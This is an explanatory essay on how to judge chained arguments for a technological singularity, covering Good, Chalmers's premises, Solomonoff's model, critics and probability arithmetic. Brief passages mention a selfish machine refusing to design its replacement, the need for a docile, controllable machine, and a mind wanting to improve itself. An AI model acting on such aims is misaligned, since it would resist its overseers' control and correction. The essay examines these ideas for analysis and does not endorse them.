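# Can a chain of plausible steps justify belief in a technological singularity? How to evaluate such arguments

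## What a chained argument for a singularity is

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises rapidly to far above human intelligence because machines have taken over the work of improving machines. The argument for expecting one usually has three steps: people build a machine about as capable as themselves, that machine or its successors surpass every human, and the machines then build better machines at a growing pace. Each step can seem likely to a reader who has accepted the one before it, while the conclusion remains doubtful.

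Can an argument of this form justify belief in its conclusion? And how should someone check it, whether they start out hopeful, worried or unimpressed?

### Good's argument

The original argument takes up one paragraph. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a definition: an ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine surpasses humans at designing machines, and it could design better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, Good's name for the runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make,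 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (That proviso bears on whether people would be glad of the explosion. It has no bearing on whether one would happen.)

The phrase "better machines" leaves a gap, because a machine could design better machines than any human can and still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than they are. It is also a better designer, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. If each one designs the more intelligent machine it is capable of designing, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

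The first step follows almost directly from Good's definition, which implies that the machine would be a superb designer. The definition doesn't show that such a machine will exist, or how large each gain would be. A series can rise forever without getting far. For example, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on increases at every stage but never reaches 2. An explosion needs gains that don't dwindle like that, and Good's paragraph contains little support for this beyond the word "unquestionably".

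Good's earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes how the process would start and what might stop it. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they would build one with that of a human baby, and for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but Good suggested that it could then be allowed to improve itself, for example by growing larger. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

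Good's confidence varied considerably across the argument. In 1965 he described the paper's conclusions as primarily his own opinions, and rated the whole development, machine and explosion together, as "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He applied "unquestionably" only to what would happen once the machine existed.

### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" came later than the argument. Chalmers credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing it in a 1983 opinion article, though the mathematician John von Neumann had used it in a related way in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958. People have since used the word to mean rather different things.

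In what Chalmers calls the loose sense, a singularity is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. Someone could expect that without believing that a machine will ever design a better machine. In the very strict sense, which borrows from mathematics and physics, speed and intelligence go to infinity at a definite moment. The core sense lies between these two and refers to an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. *The Singularity: A Reply*, by Chalmers, defines it as a rapid increase to superintelligence, or intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent generation. From here on, this report uses "technological singularity" in the core sense.

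The choice of sense matters because either side can seem to win the argument by switching senses. An advocate can cite evidence of fast technological change, which supports a singularity only in the loose sense, and then conclude that superintelligence is coming. A critic can point out that nothing physical becomes infinite, which rules out a singularity in the strict sense but doesn't refute Good's argument. Chalmers accepts that finite energy alone would rule out endless improvement, but the physical limits might still be far above the capacity of human brains.

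### The speed explosion

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". The shortening time scale is a separate idea from the rising intelligence. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion and traces it to the artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff.

The simplest version comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, and machines with human-level ability become the designers. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time the machines have doubled their speed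 infinitely many times.

Solomonoff's own model has more in it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, took the cost of computing to halve every four years and asked what would happen once computers could join the research. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

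d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as the money buys computing power. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the constant *A* so that a community of size 1 would halve the cost in four years. When the machine researchers equal the humans, *c* is 2 and the halving time falls to two years. As computing gets cheaper, the same money adds more researchers, who make computing cheaper still, and for any positive rate of spending *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is about 11 years away if the yearly budget would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, and under five years away if the budget is ten times as large.

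Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, warning that an infinity in science usually means the equations break down as the infinite point approaches. Solomonoff settled for a growth factor of at least 100 in those 11 years, which would still be startling. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) also backed away from the simpler series, explaining that it was meant to illustrate positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified continuing the doubling time forever.

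Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered an early statement of Yudkowsky's argument by remarking that computer power does not equal smartness. Chalmers likewise treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. The two can also combine. Chalmers imagines each generation of machines taking two years of its own working time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as the first and about 2.6 times as intelligent, though the second figure is meaningful only if intelligence can be measured on a suitable scale.

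### Chains and nets

A chained argument is one whose conclusion depends on several developments, or steps, all happening, each building on the ones before. Suppose a man assures his family that his sister Rosa will be at a wedding by noon. He reasons that her train will arrive at ten, she will catch the morning's only bus at quarter past, and the bus will get through before the police close the road at eleven. If the train is an hour late, she will miss the bus, however reliable it is.

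The linguist Christian Plantin, in *Convergent — Linked — Serial*, gives the example of someone who decides to buy a computer because the old one is ageing, a favourite brand is on discount and a bonus has just come in. Each of these is a reason by itself, so if the discount has expired, the other two still count. Plantin calls such arguments convergent and compares them to a net, which can still catch fish (at least the biggest ones) after one link in the mesh has broken. In a chain of demonstration, by contrast, one invalid step makes the whole argument fail. The philosopher Charles Peirce, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), advised philosophers to trust the number and variety of their arguments, and to reason with a cable of many slender fibres instead of a chain no stronger than its weakest link.

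By that standard the argument for a singularity starts at a disadvantage, and its advocates can't just turn it into a cable, because the later developments depend on the earlier ones. No machine will design its successor until there is a machine that can design. Advocates can, however, support a single step with several arguments. Chalmers, for instance, offers the emulation of a human brain as one argument for human-level AI, and a second good argument for the same step would strengthen the chain without lengthening it.

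Counting the supports takes some care, though, because two strands can share an assumption. Good's argument and Solomonoff's both depend on machines that can do the work of human researchers, so both fail if no such machine ever arrives.

Refuting one step in a chain also doesn't refute the conclusion, because there may be another route to it. Rosa may miss the bus but get a lift from a cousin. Good described a similar alternative in 1962. If machine intelligence did have a ceiling, he argued, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred human geniuses, who might then try to remove the ceiling.

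### Credence, prior and conditional probability

The brother's logic is valid. If the train, the bus and the road all turn out as he expects, Rosa will be there by noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls this kind of argument deductive, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. But the brother only thinks his premises are likely, so he needs numbers for how likely they are.

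A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Bayesianism* (Metcalf, 2022) uses the example of a card drawn from a shuffled deck and laid face down. Four of the 52 cards are aces, so the probability that this one is an ace is 4/52, or about 7.7%. This is the prior probability, the credence a person gives to a claim before weighing the evidence under discussion.

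Now let a friend peek and report, truthfully, that the card has a letter in its corner. Sixteen cards have one (the aces, kings, queens and jacks), and four of those are aces, so the probability rises to 25%. This is the conditional probability of an ace given a letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* has the general formula, in which P(S/T) is the probability of S given T:

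P(S/T) = P(S&T) / P(T)

For the card, that is 4/52 divided by 16/52, or one quarter.

In a chained argument, the conditional probability of a step is its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Say Rosa has made the journey ten times. The train was punctual on eight of them, and on six of those eight she caught the bus. If the past is a fair guide, the probability that she catches the bus given a punctual train is 6/8, or 75%. The probability that the train is punctual and she catches the bus is 6/10, or 60%. People can easily quote the 75% when the question calls for the 60%. Good's "unquestionably" describes a conditional probability, like the 75%, because it takes the ultraintelligent machine as given, whereas "more probable than not" describes an unconditional one, like the 60%.

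Keeping the two apart also shows where people disagree. One doubter might give human-level machines a 20% chance of ever arriving, but think a singularity would be 90% likely if they did. Another might give the machines a 90% chance of arriving, but think a singularity would then be only 20% likely. Both give an 18% chance that the machines will arrive and a singularity will follow. Yet if the machines did arrive, the first doubter would have to raise that estimate to 90%, and the second only to 20%.

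Since 2025, AI systems have played a growing part in AI research, which Good's and Solomonoff's arguments both depend on. Researchers can therefore now measure some steps that Good and Solomonoff could only conjecture.

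## Writing the argument out step by step

Good's paragraph goes from one clever machine to the end of human invention in a few sentences, which makes the argument hard to check. It is easier to check when written out as separate claims, each of which could be false. Chalmers did this in 2010, and a journal then gathered 26 commentaries on his version.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. Greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (His own labels are AI, AI+ and AI++.) The argument then goes:

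1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

He calls the first three lines the equivalence premise, the extension premise and the amplification premise. Only the amplification premise relies on Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines. Human engineers alone could make the other two true.

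In the bracketed phrases, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the two, so it also means roughly within centuries, with an extra century or so allowed. These generous limits make the premises easier to accept but the conclusion weaker. A reader could accept the whole argument and still expect no superintelligence in the lifetime of anyone now alive. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Anyone arguing for a faster explosion has to defend stronger premises.

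Without a time limit, on the other hand, the conclusion would hardly be worth arguing about. Hanson complained in his commentary that it was already too weak, because IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture also develops, so intelligence would eventually reach any level. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds only 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but they would not be as far above today's humans as humans are above mice.

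"Absent defeaters" also needs careful reading. Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back, or motivational, such as a decision by people or the machines themselves not to continue. Chalmers deliberately avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the argument would then conclude only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it, which is trivially true. A limit on possible intelligence, for instance, is not a defeater; if the limit is low, one of the premises is false.

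The boundary is blurred in places, and he admits that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. Suppose machines know how to design a superintelligence, but the world cannot supply enough electricity to build it. An advocate could call the shortage a defeater and say that the argument was right, while a critic could say that the machines never had the capacity, so the amplification premise was false. Since no superintelligence gets built in either case, the argument's conclusion is not yet a forecast. To get the probability that a singularity will actually happen, one has to add the premise that no defeater will intervene, and support that too.

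### The arguments under the premises

Smaller arguments support each premise. For the equivalence premise, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine (a complex system whose parts obey laws), that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be human-level AI. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

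Critics have attacked all three claims. Someone who thinks a nonphysical mind steers the brain can deny that the brain is a machine. Chalmers considers this view possible but poorly supported. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that the artificial system need not be a computer, as long as it uses whatever processes the brain uses. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

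The claim that people will be able to simulate a brain within centuries seems the weakest of the three. When a commentator suggested that the brain might be too complex, Chalmers allowed a century for simulating cells, their connections and their plasticity, another for the remaining structure, and a third for a body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science.

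Evolution provides a second argument for the equivalence premise. It produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. One objection is that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Explanations that require enormous luck are usually bad, but Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in their commentary that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders how hard it was lives on a planet where it did. Its evolution here is therefore weak evidence that it was easy. Chalmers agreed with them that intelligence in octopuses, which evolved separately, is better evidence. Still, in 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the premise.

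Chalmers supports the extension premise by arguing that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because it produces human-level intelligence but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

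So the main argument for the equivalence premise relies on a method, brain emulation, that does not directly support the extension premise. Chalmers expects emulated brains to speed up the search for another method, for example by running on faster hardware. That is plausible, but it is one more thing that has to happen. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, avoids this problem because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. But the emulation argument gives no reason to think that machine learning will reach the human level. A reader should therefore follow one method through all the premises, instead of picking the most persuasive method for each one.

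The support for the amplification premise is more mathematical. Let δ (delta) be the amount by which the first greater-than-human machine exceeds its creator in intelligence. If every machine creates a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, enough generations will add up to superintelligence. This depends on the assumption that more intelligent designers can always make correspondingly more intelligent machines. That assumption is called the proportionality thesis, and a later section tests it.

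### What writing it out achieves

Chalmers wanted his numbered premises to show exactly what an opponent must deny to reject the conclusion, though he did not expect them to settle the matter. People can then assess what the denial implies. Denying that the brain is a machine, for instance, probably commits a person to some form of dualism, the view that part of the mind is nonphysical.

Two years later Chalmers judged that this had been "partially successful". Seven commentators rejected the singularity outright. Three, Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky, engaged with the premises in detail, while the other four expressed doubts without really doing so. One of the four, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, feared that AI would lack understanding. Chalmers replied that the arguments for each premise still apply if one replaces "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout.

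The same kind of substitution can expose a weakness. A teacher in a Berkeley audience suggested applying the argument to teaching, and Chalmers wrote it out. A superteacher is someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone will believe its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that it might fail because nobody can train a superteacher, or because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Since the two arguments share a form, an advocate of the singularity has to explain why designing machines is different from teaching.

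### Two sceptical versions

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a talk on the singularity in New York. Writing for IEET, a website on emerging technologies, he complained that Chalmers refused to define the three levels of AI, gave no reasons for the premises, and counted anything that might get in the way as a defeater.

This may have been a fair criticism of the talk, but the published paper defines the levels, argues for each premise and limits what counts as a defeater. Pigliucci also doubted that anyone can measure intelligence well enough to compare such different systems, and this objection is harder to answer. Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that people care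 about and that rises with G. If people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, then, absent defeaters, G will explode and so will H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

Pigliucci had heard about G in the talk and found it too vague. He has a point, since naming programming as a candidate doesn't show that programming ability amplifies itself. But naming a candidate replaces a dispute about what "intelligence" means with a question people can investigate.

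The software developer Maciej Ceglowski wrote out premises in order to attack the conclusion. His talk, which appeared as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), reconstructs the argument of a book by Bostrom with the same title. It has six premises:

- Thinking minds exist.
- The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, so people could in principle copy it.
- Many kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level. (In the same way, a motorcycle is faster than a cheetah, though evolution had no direct path to motorcycles.)
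- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
- An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
- Whatever its goals, such a mind would want to improve itself.

This list has some gaps compared with Chalmers's version. Its first four premises are about what exists or could exist, and none of the six states that anyone will build a human-level machine. The last premise is about what a machine would want, which Chalmers deals with under defeaters. No premise states that a machine could keep improving itself by worthwhile amounts. Someone could therefore accept all six and still consistently reject the singularity, because they think each improvement will be harder than the one before. The leap from such modest premises to a runaway machine looks like a trick partly because a premise is missing.

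Ceglowski's version also has a different conclusion, disaster, so it needs premises about the machine's goals. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) separates these questions by dividing the debate into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. It also warns that such divisions can hide connections between the parts and obscure some issues, which is a good reason to compare more than one version.

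### What each step rests on

Once the claims are on paper, each needs a label for its kind of support, and four labels are enough for most purposes. A claim rests on *demonstration* if the thing has already happened or follows from a definition. It rests on a *measured trend* if someone has recorded the exact quantity it concerns over time. It rests on *extrapolation* if it extends a pattern beyond the cases people have examined, either into the future or into another field. It rests on *bare possibility* if its only support is that nothing known rules it out. The labels are not probabilities. For example, the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow is an extrapolation, but it is almost certain.

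Here is how the main claims under Chalmers's premises come out, on the support he gave them in 2010:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| Evolution produced human-level intelligence | Demonstration |
| People can therefore produce it within centuries | Bare possibility |
| The brain is a machine | Extrapolation from the body's other organs |
| People will be able to emulate a brain within centuries | Extrapolation from progress in simulating biology |
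| Human-level AI will come from an extendible method | Extrapolation from the way other software improves |
| Improving an extendible method gives greater-than-human AI | Demonstration (by definition) |
| More intelligent designers keep making correspondingly more intelligent machines | Bare possibility |

Some of these labels are debatable, but no claim in the table rests on a measured trend. Chalmers chose not to rely on the best-known trend in this debate, the growth of computing power. He thought the greatest obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

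### How the "if" gets lost

Labels of this kind are easy to forget once the discussion moves on to consequences. The philosopher Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, described how this happens in debates about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. Someone begins a sentence with a technology that might be possible but is improbable, and ends it with a consequence that calls for attention now, by which point people are treating the technology as inevitable. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

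Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If people could conquer it, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. Nordmann thinks this conditional is true and legitimate. In its foreshortened form, anyone who doubts that medical research can deliver immortality within a relevant period becomes complicit in murder, even though nobody has produced evidence in the meantime that the research will succeed.

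Nordmann describes several ways in which an "if" disappears from an argument. People may treat the existence of predictions as evidence for them. He quotes a newspaper article that calls brain implants anything but far-fetched because they belong to the most conservative of a range of scenarios. People may also describe a new kind of technology as more of an old kind, as when the bioethicist Arthur Caplan compared human enhancement to agriculture and plumbing. Nordmann answers that plumbing makes the world more manageable for people with limits but doesn't change those limits. Finally, people may confuse physical possibility, which covers everything the laws of nature allow, with technical possibility, which covers what people can build. Part of the emulation argument is open to this last objection. Chalmers reasons that one can emulate any machine by simulating its microphysical processes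 closely enough. That is a claim about physical possibility, but his premise requires emulation to be technically possible by a certain time.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. When warned that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if current trends continued, people asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, which are questions about present conditions. Nobody worked out an ethics of underwater life. He wants people to start with such questions about imagined technologies too, partly because ethical attention is scarce and focusing it on remote futures means neglecting the technologies already changing people's lives.

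Writing an argument out helps prevent foreshortening because it keeps each "if" visible. Chalmers's extension and amplification premises both begin with "if". His conclusion is unconditional only because his equivalence premise is that there will be human-level AI, with no "if" attached. If the support for that premise shows only that human-level AI is possible, the argument shows at most that superintelligence is possible.

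### Extrapolating an extrapolation

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) turned to the singularity itself, mainly criticizing the use of Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months. The law has held up well for computer chips, partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Chip makers have never denied that it will eventually meet physical limits. Nordmann argues that advocates of the singularity first extend the curve indefinitely and then apply it to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the cognitive sciences. Either step could fail by itself, and the second applies the curve to fields where no industry has made it hold.

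One of his examples is the "lab on a chip", which gets more and more measurements from a single drop of blood. Some people infer that doctors will soon tell patients about many future diseases they cannot treat. But more measurements don't amount to a diagnosis without great advances in pathology and physiology, and doctors already have more data than they can use.

He also denies that technology is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. He was born in 1956 and has mainly seen the growth of information technology. This is a reasonable challenge to a singularity in the loose sense of ever faster technological change. It does little to weaken Good's argument, which doesn't depend on acceleration before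 machines start designing machines.

Nordmann's last point is that experts are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own disciplines, but in a large collaboration they have to take the contributions of other disciplines on trust. A chained argument for a singularity draws on computing, neuroscience and economics, so each expert might doubt the step they know best and believe the rest. This worry is reasonable, though experts are not always the doubters in their own field. Among Chalmers's commentators, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber held that his own self-improving programs were already well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers, an outsider to the field, urged caution about researchers' bold claims for their own frameworks and asked for evidence that anyone could build such programs within a century.

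### In defence of speculation

Several writers have defended speculative ethics against this criticism. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that confining ethics to likely or current issues would leave science without guidance and rule out some of its most important projects. She argued that a bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. Roache considers the question of speculation a distraction, and thinks ethicists should concentrate on whatever does most to protect and promote what is valuable. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculative thinking can reveal values, questions and ways of framing an issue that would otherwise go unnoticed. In medical ethics, Johnson and Romanis warn in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (2023) that judging all work by its practical impact could wrongly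 restrict speculative work.

Nordmann can accept much of this. He does not object to far-fetched scenarios as thought experiments, which philosophers learn from without believing. He and Roache disagree mainly about how much attention an unlikely future deserves, and Roache's position seems stronger, because the size of a possible loss matters as well as its probability. But none of these replies makes any step of a chained argument more probable, so they give good reasons to think about a singularity without yet giving reasons to expect one.

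### A forecast that has come due

Nordmann used the same example in both papers. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer. Four years later they could send 40, or five letters a minute. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on such devices, "a similar rate of progress" might make communication about as fast as natural speech by 2020, a date that has now passed.

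The minutes don't explain the calculation, so here is an attempt to reconstruct it. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Patients in 2006 managed one word a minute, counting five letters to a word, so they needed a 160-fold improvement. The measured growth was twentyfold in four years. If that rate had continued, they would have reached the speed of speech around the end of 2012, and 36,000 words a minute by 2020. If their speed had instead risen by another 38 bits a minute every four years, they would have reached about four words a minute by 2020. Reaching the speed of speech in 2020 would require a doubling every 23 months, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law. This may be a coincidence, but it fits Nordmann's suspicion that the law was the implicit standard behind the forecast.

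The forecast failed. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review of the field, reports that around 2020, patients who moved a cursor to select letters wrote about 8 words a minute, and a patient who imagined writing by hand wrote 18.

Then progress sped up. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported 62 words a minute, 3.4 times the previous record. The patient could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that paralyses the muscles. The system got 23.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. A second team reached 78 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, another review. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient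 speak with 99% accuracy*, described a man who had used his implant at home for two years with no researchers present, producing 2 million words at 56 words a minute. The system was 99% accurate in controlled tests. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* reported that researchers had turned brain signals directly into a voice with a delay of 10 milliseconds. A reanalysis found word intelligibility of 94%, though experts still wanted tests in real time.

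The extrapolators were therefore wrong about the date, and the speeds reported up to June 2026 were still less than half the speed of conversation. They were right to expect very large gains, but the gains did not come from the method behind their curve, in which patients spelled out words by concentrating. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a newer system in which the patient tries to speak and electrodes record activity in a part of the brain that controls movement. Software identifies a speech sound every 80 milliseconds, and language models turn the sounds into words.

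Nordmann's record is also mixed. He was right that the curve gave no good reason to expect speech by 2020. He also wrote that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to a speech-like communication of thought. That remains true, because the new implants decode attempts to speak, not thoughts. But in 2008 he called the need for great concentration "the critical limit", and said that easing it would take far more knowledge of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain. Researchers eased it without that knowledge, by recording the signals for moving the mouth. A reader who concluded from his article that fast speech through an implant was a fantasy would have been wrong within 15 years.

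Concentration turned out to limit only one method, and researchers reached much of the goal by another. This counts against forecasts that extend a single technique's curve to a date, and equally against sceptics who refute such a curve and then dismiss the goal. Chalmers's equivalence premise is better protected because it leaves the method open and allows centuries, but we can therefore infer very little from it about timing.

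### A checklist

1. Write the conclusion first, with a date and a definition of each key term.
2. Write every step as a sentence that could be false. If someone can accept all the steps and still reject the conclusion, find the missing one.
3. Give qualifications such as "absent defeaters" a line of their own.
4. Label the support for each step: demonstration, measured trend, extrapolation or bare possibility.
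5. Follow a single route, such as emulation or machine learning, from the first step to the last.
6. For any trend, write down which method it measures and between which dates, then redo the sum.
7. Note which field's experts can judge each step, and whether they are the ones vouching for it.
8. Read the conclusion again and put back any "if" that has gone missing.

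## Combining the probabilities of the steps

Once the steps are written down, a person can give each one a probability and calculate the probability of the whole chain. The numbers in this section are invented to show the arithmetic, unless they come from a named source. Choosing realistic numbers is a separate problem with its own errors.

### The chain rule

The formula for conditional probability, turned round, gives the probability that two things both happen:

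P(A&B) = P(A) × P(B/A)

Adding a third step gives

P(A&B&C) = P(A) × P(B/A) × P(C/A&B)

and so on for any number of steps. This is the chain rule. Each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

Rosa's ten journeys show why multiplying the probabilities works, provided each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Her train was on time for eight of the ten, and she caught the bus on six of those eight. Suppose the bus arrived in time on five of those six. The chance that everything goes right is then 8/10 × 6/8 × 5/6 = 5/10, which is the fraction of journeys that succeeded.

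People often mistakenly multiply unconditional probabilities instead. Rosa never catches the bus when her train is late, so her train was on time for all six of the ten journeys on which she caught the bus. The probability that both went right is therefore 0.6, but multiplying 0.8 for the train by 0.6 for the bus gives 0.48. The 0.6 for the bus already accounts for late trains, so multiplying it by 0.8 counts them twice.

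Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of the steps toward a singularity can give too low a result when one step implies another. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a probability of 0.5 and greater-than-human AI a probability of 0.4. By Chalmers's definitions, any greater-than-human AI is also a human-level AI, so the chance of both is 0.4. Multiplying the two figures would give 0.2, half the right answer.

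### Six steps at 0.9

Suppose an argument has six steps, each with a probability of 0.9. If each probability is already conditional on the earlier steps being true, the chain rule gives a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, that all six are true, and no further adjustment for dependence between the steps is needed.

If the figures are unconditional, 0.53 is correct when the steps are independent, meaning that whether some succeed makes no difference to the chances of the others. If nobody knows how the steps depend on one another, the answer could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Among 100 equally likely futures, for example, each step would fail in ten. In the worst case, the failures never overlap, so 60 futures contain a failure and all six steps succeed in the other 40. In the best case, all six steps fail in the same ten futures and succeed in the other 90.

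These limits are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For *n* steps with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

lowest possible value = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1), or 0 if that is negative

highest possible value = the smallest of the *p*s

The probabilities of the six steps add up to 5.4, so the probability that all six are true is at least 5.4 − 5 = 0.4. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates this kind of limit with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The matches must overlap by at least 0.7 and at most 0.8. Their lengths represent the probabilities of two statements, and the overlap represents the probability that both are true.

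The bounds are less informative when the steps are more doubtful. Six steps that each have a probability of 0.5 could have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.5, though it would be 0.016 if the steps were independent.

In a strict chain, where no step can happen without the one before, the probability of the whole chain always equals the upper limit, because any future that contains the last step also contains all the others. Someone who gives each of six such steps an unconditional probability of 0.9 must therefore give the whole chain 0.9. They must also believe that once the first step has happened, the other five are certain to follow. People who say "90% for each step" usually mean 90% if the earlier steps happen, which makes the probability of the whole chain about 0.53.

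### Common causes

Steps are seldom independent, because a single fact can affect several of them. Suppose that six technical steps all depend partly on whether today's researchers have the right basic method. There is a 5/6 chance that they do, in which case each step has a probability of 0.98. If they don't, each step has a probability of only 0.5. The overall probability of each step is then

5/6 × 0.98 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.9

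as before. But the probability that all six succeed is

5/6 × 0.98⁶ + 1/6 × 0.5⁶ = 0.74

which is a good deal more than 0.53. The steps tend to succeed together or fail together. The chain rule gives the same answer, because each success is evidence that the method is right. The first factor is 0.9, the second rises to 0.94, and by the sixth it is 0.98. Someone who multiplies 0.9 by itself six times has forgotten what they would learn on the way.

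A common cause can also make one step less likely when it makes another more likely. Suppose there is an even chance of an investment boom in AI. With a boom, human-level AI has a 0.9 chance of arriving by some date, but there is only a 0.3 chance that alarmed governments will let the work continue. Without a boom, the chances are 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.6. If the steps were independent, the probability of both would be 0.36, but it is actually 0.27, with or without the boom.

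Risk analysts in engineering face the same difficulty. A review from Sandia National Laboratories covers ways to calculate bounds when information about dependence is incomplete. It also covers the "most pervasive and dangerous myths" that analysts believe about dependence.

### Adams's theorem

The philosopher Ernest Adams started from logic. Suppose an argument is valid but its premises are only probable. How improbable could the conclusion be?

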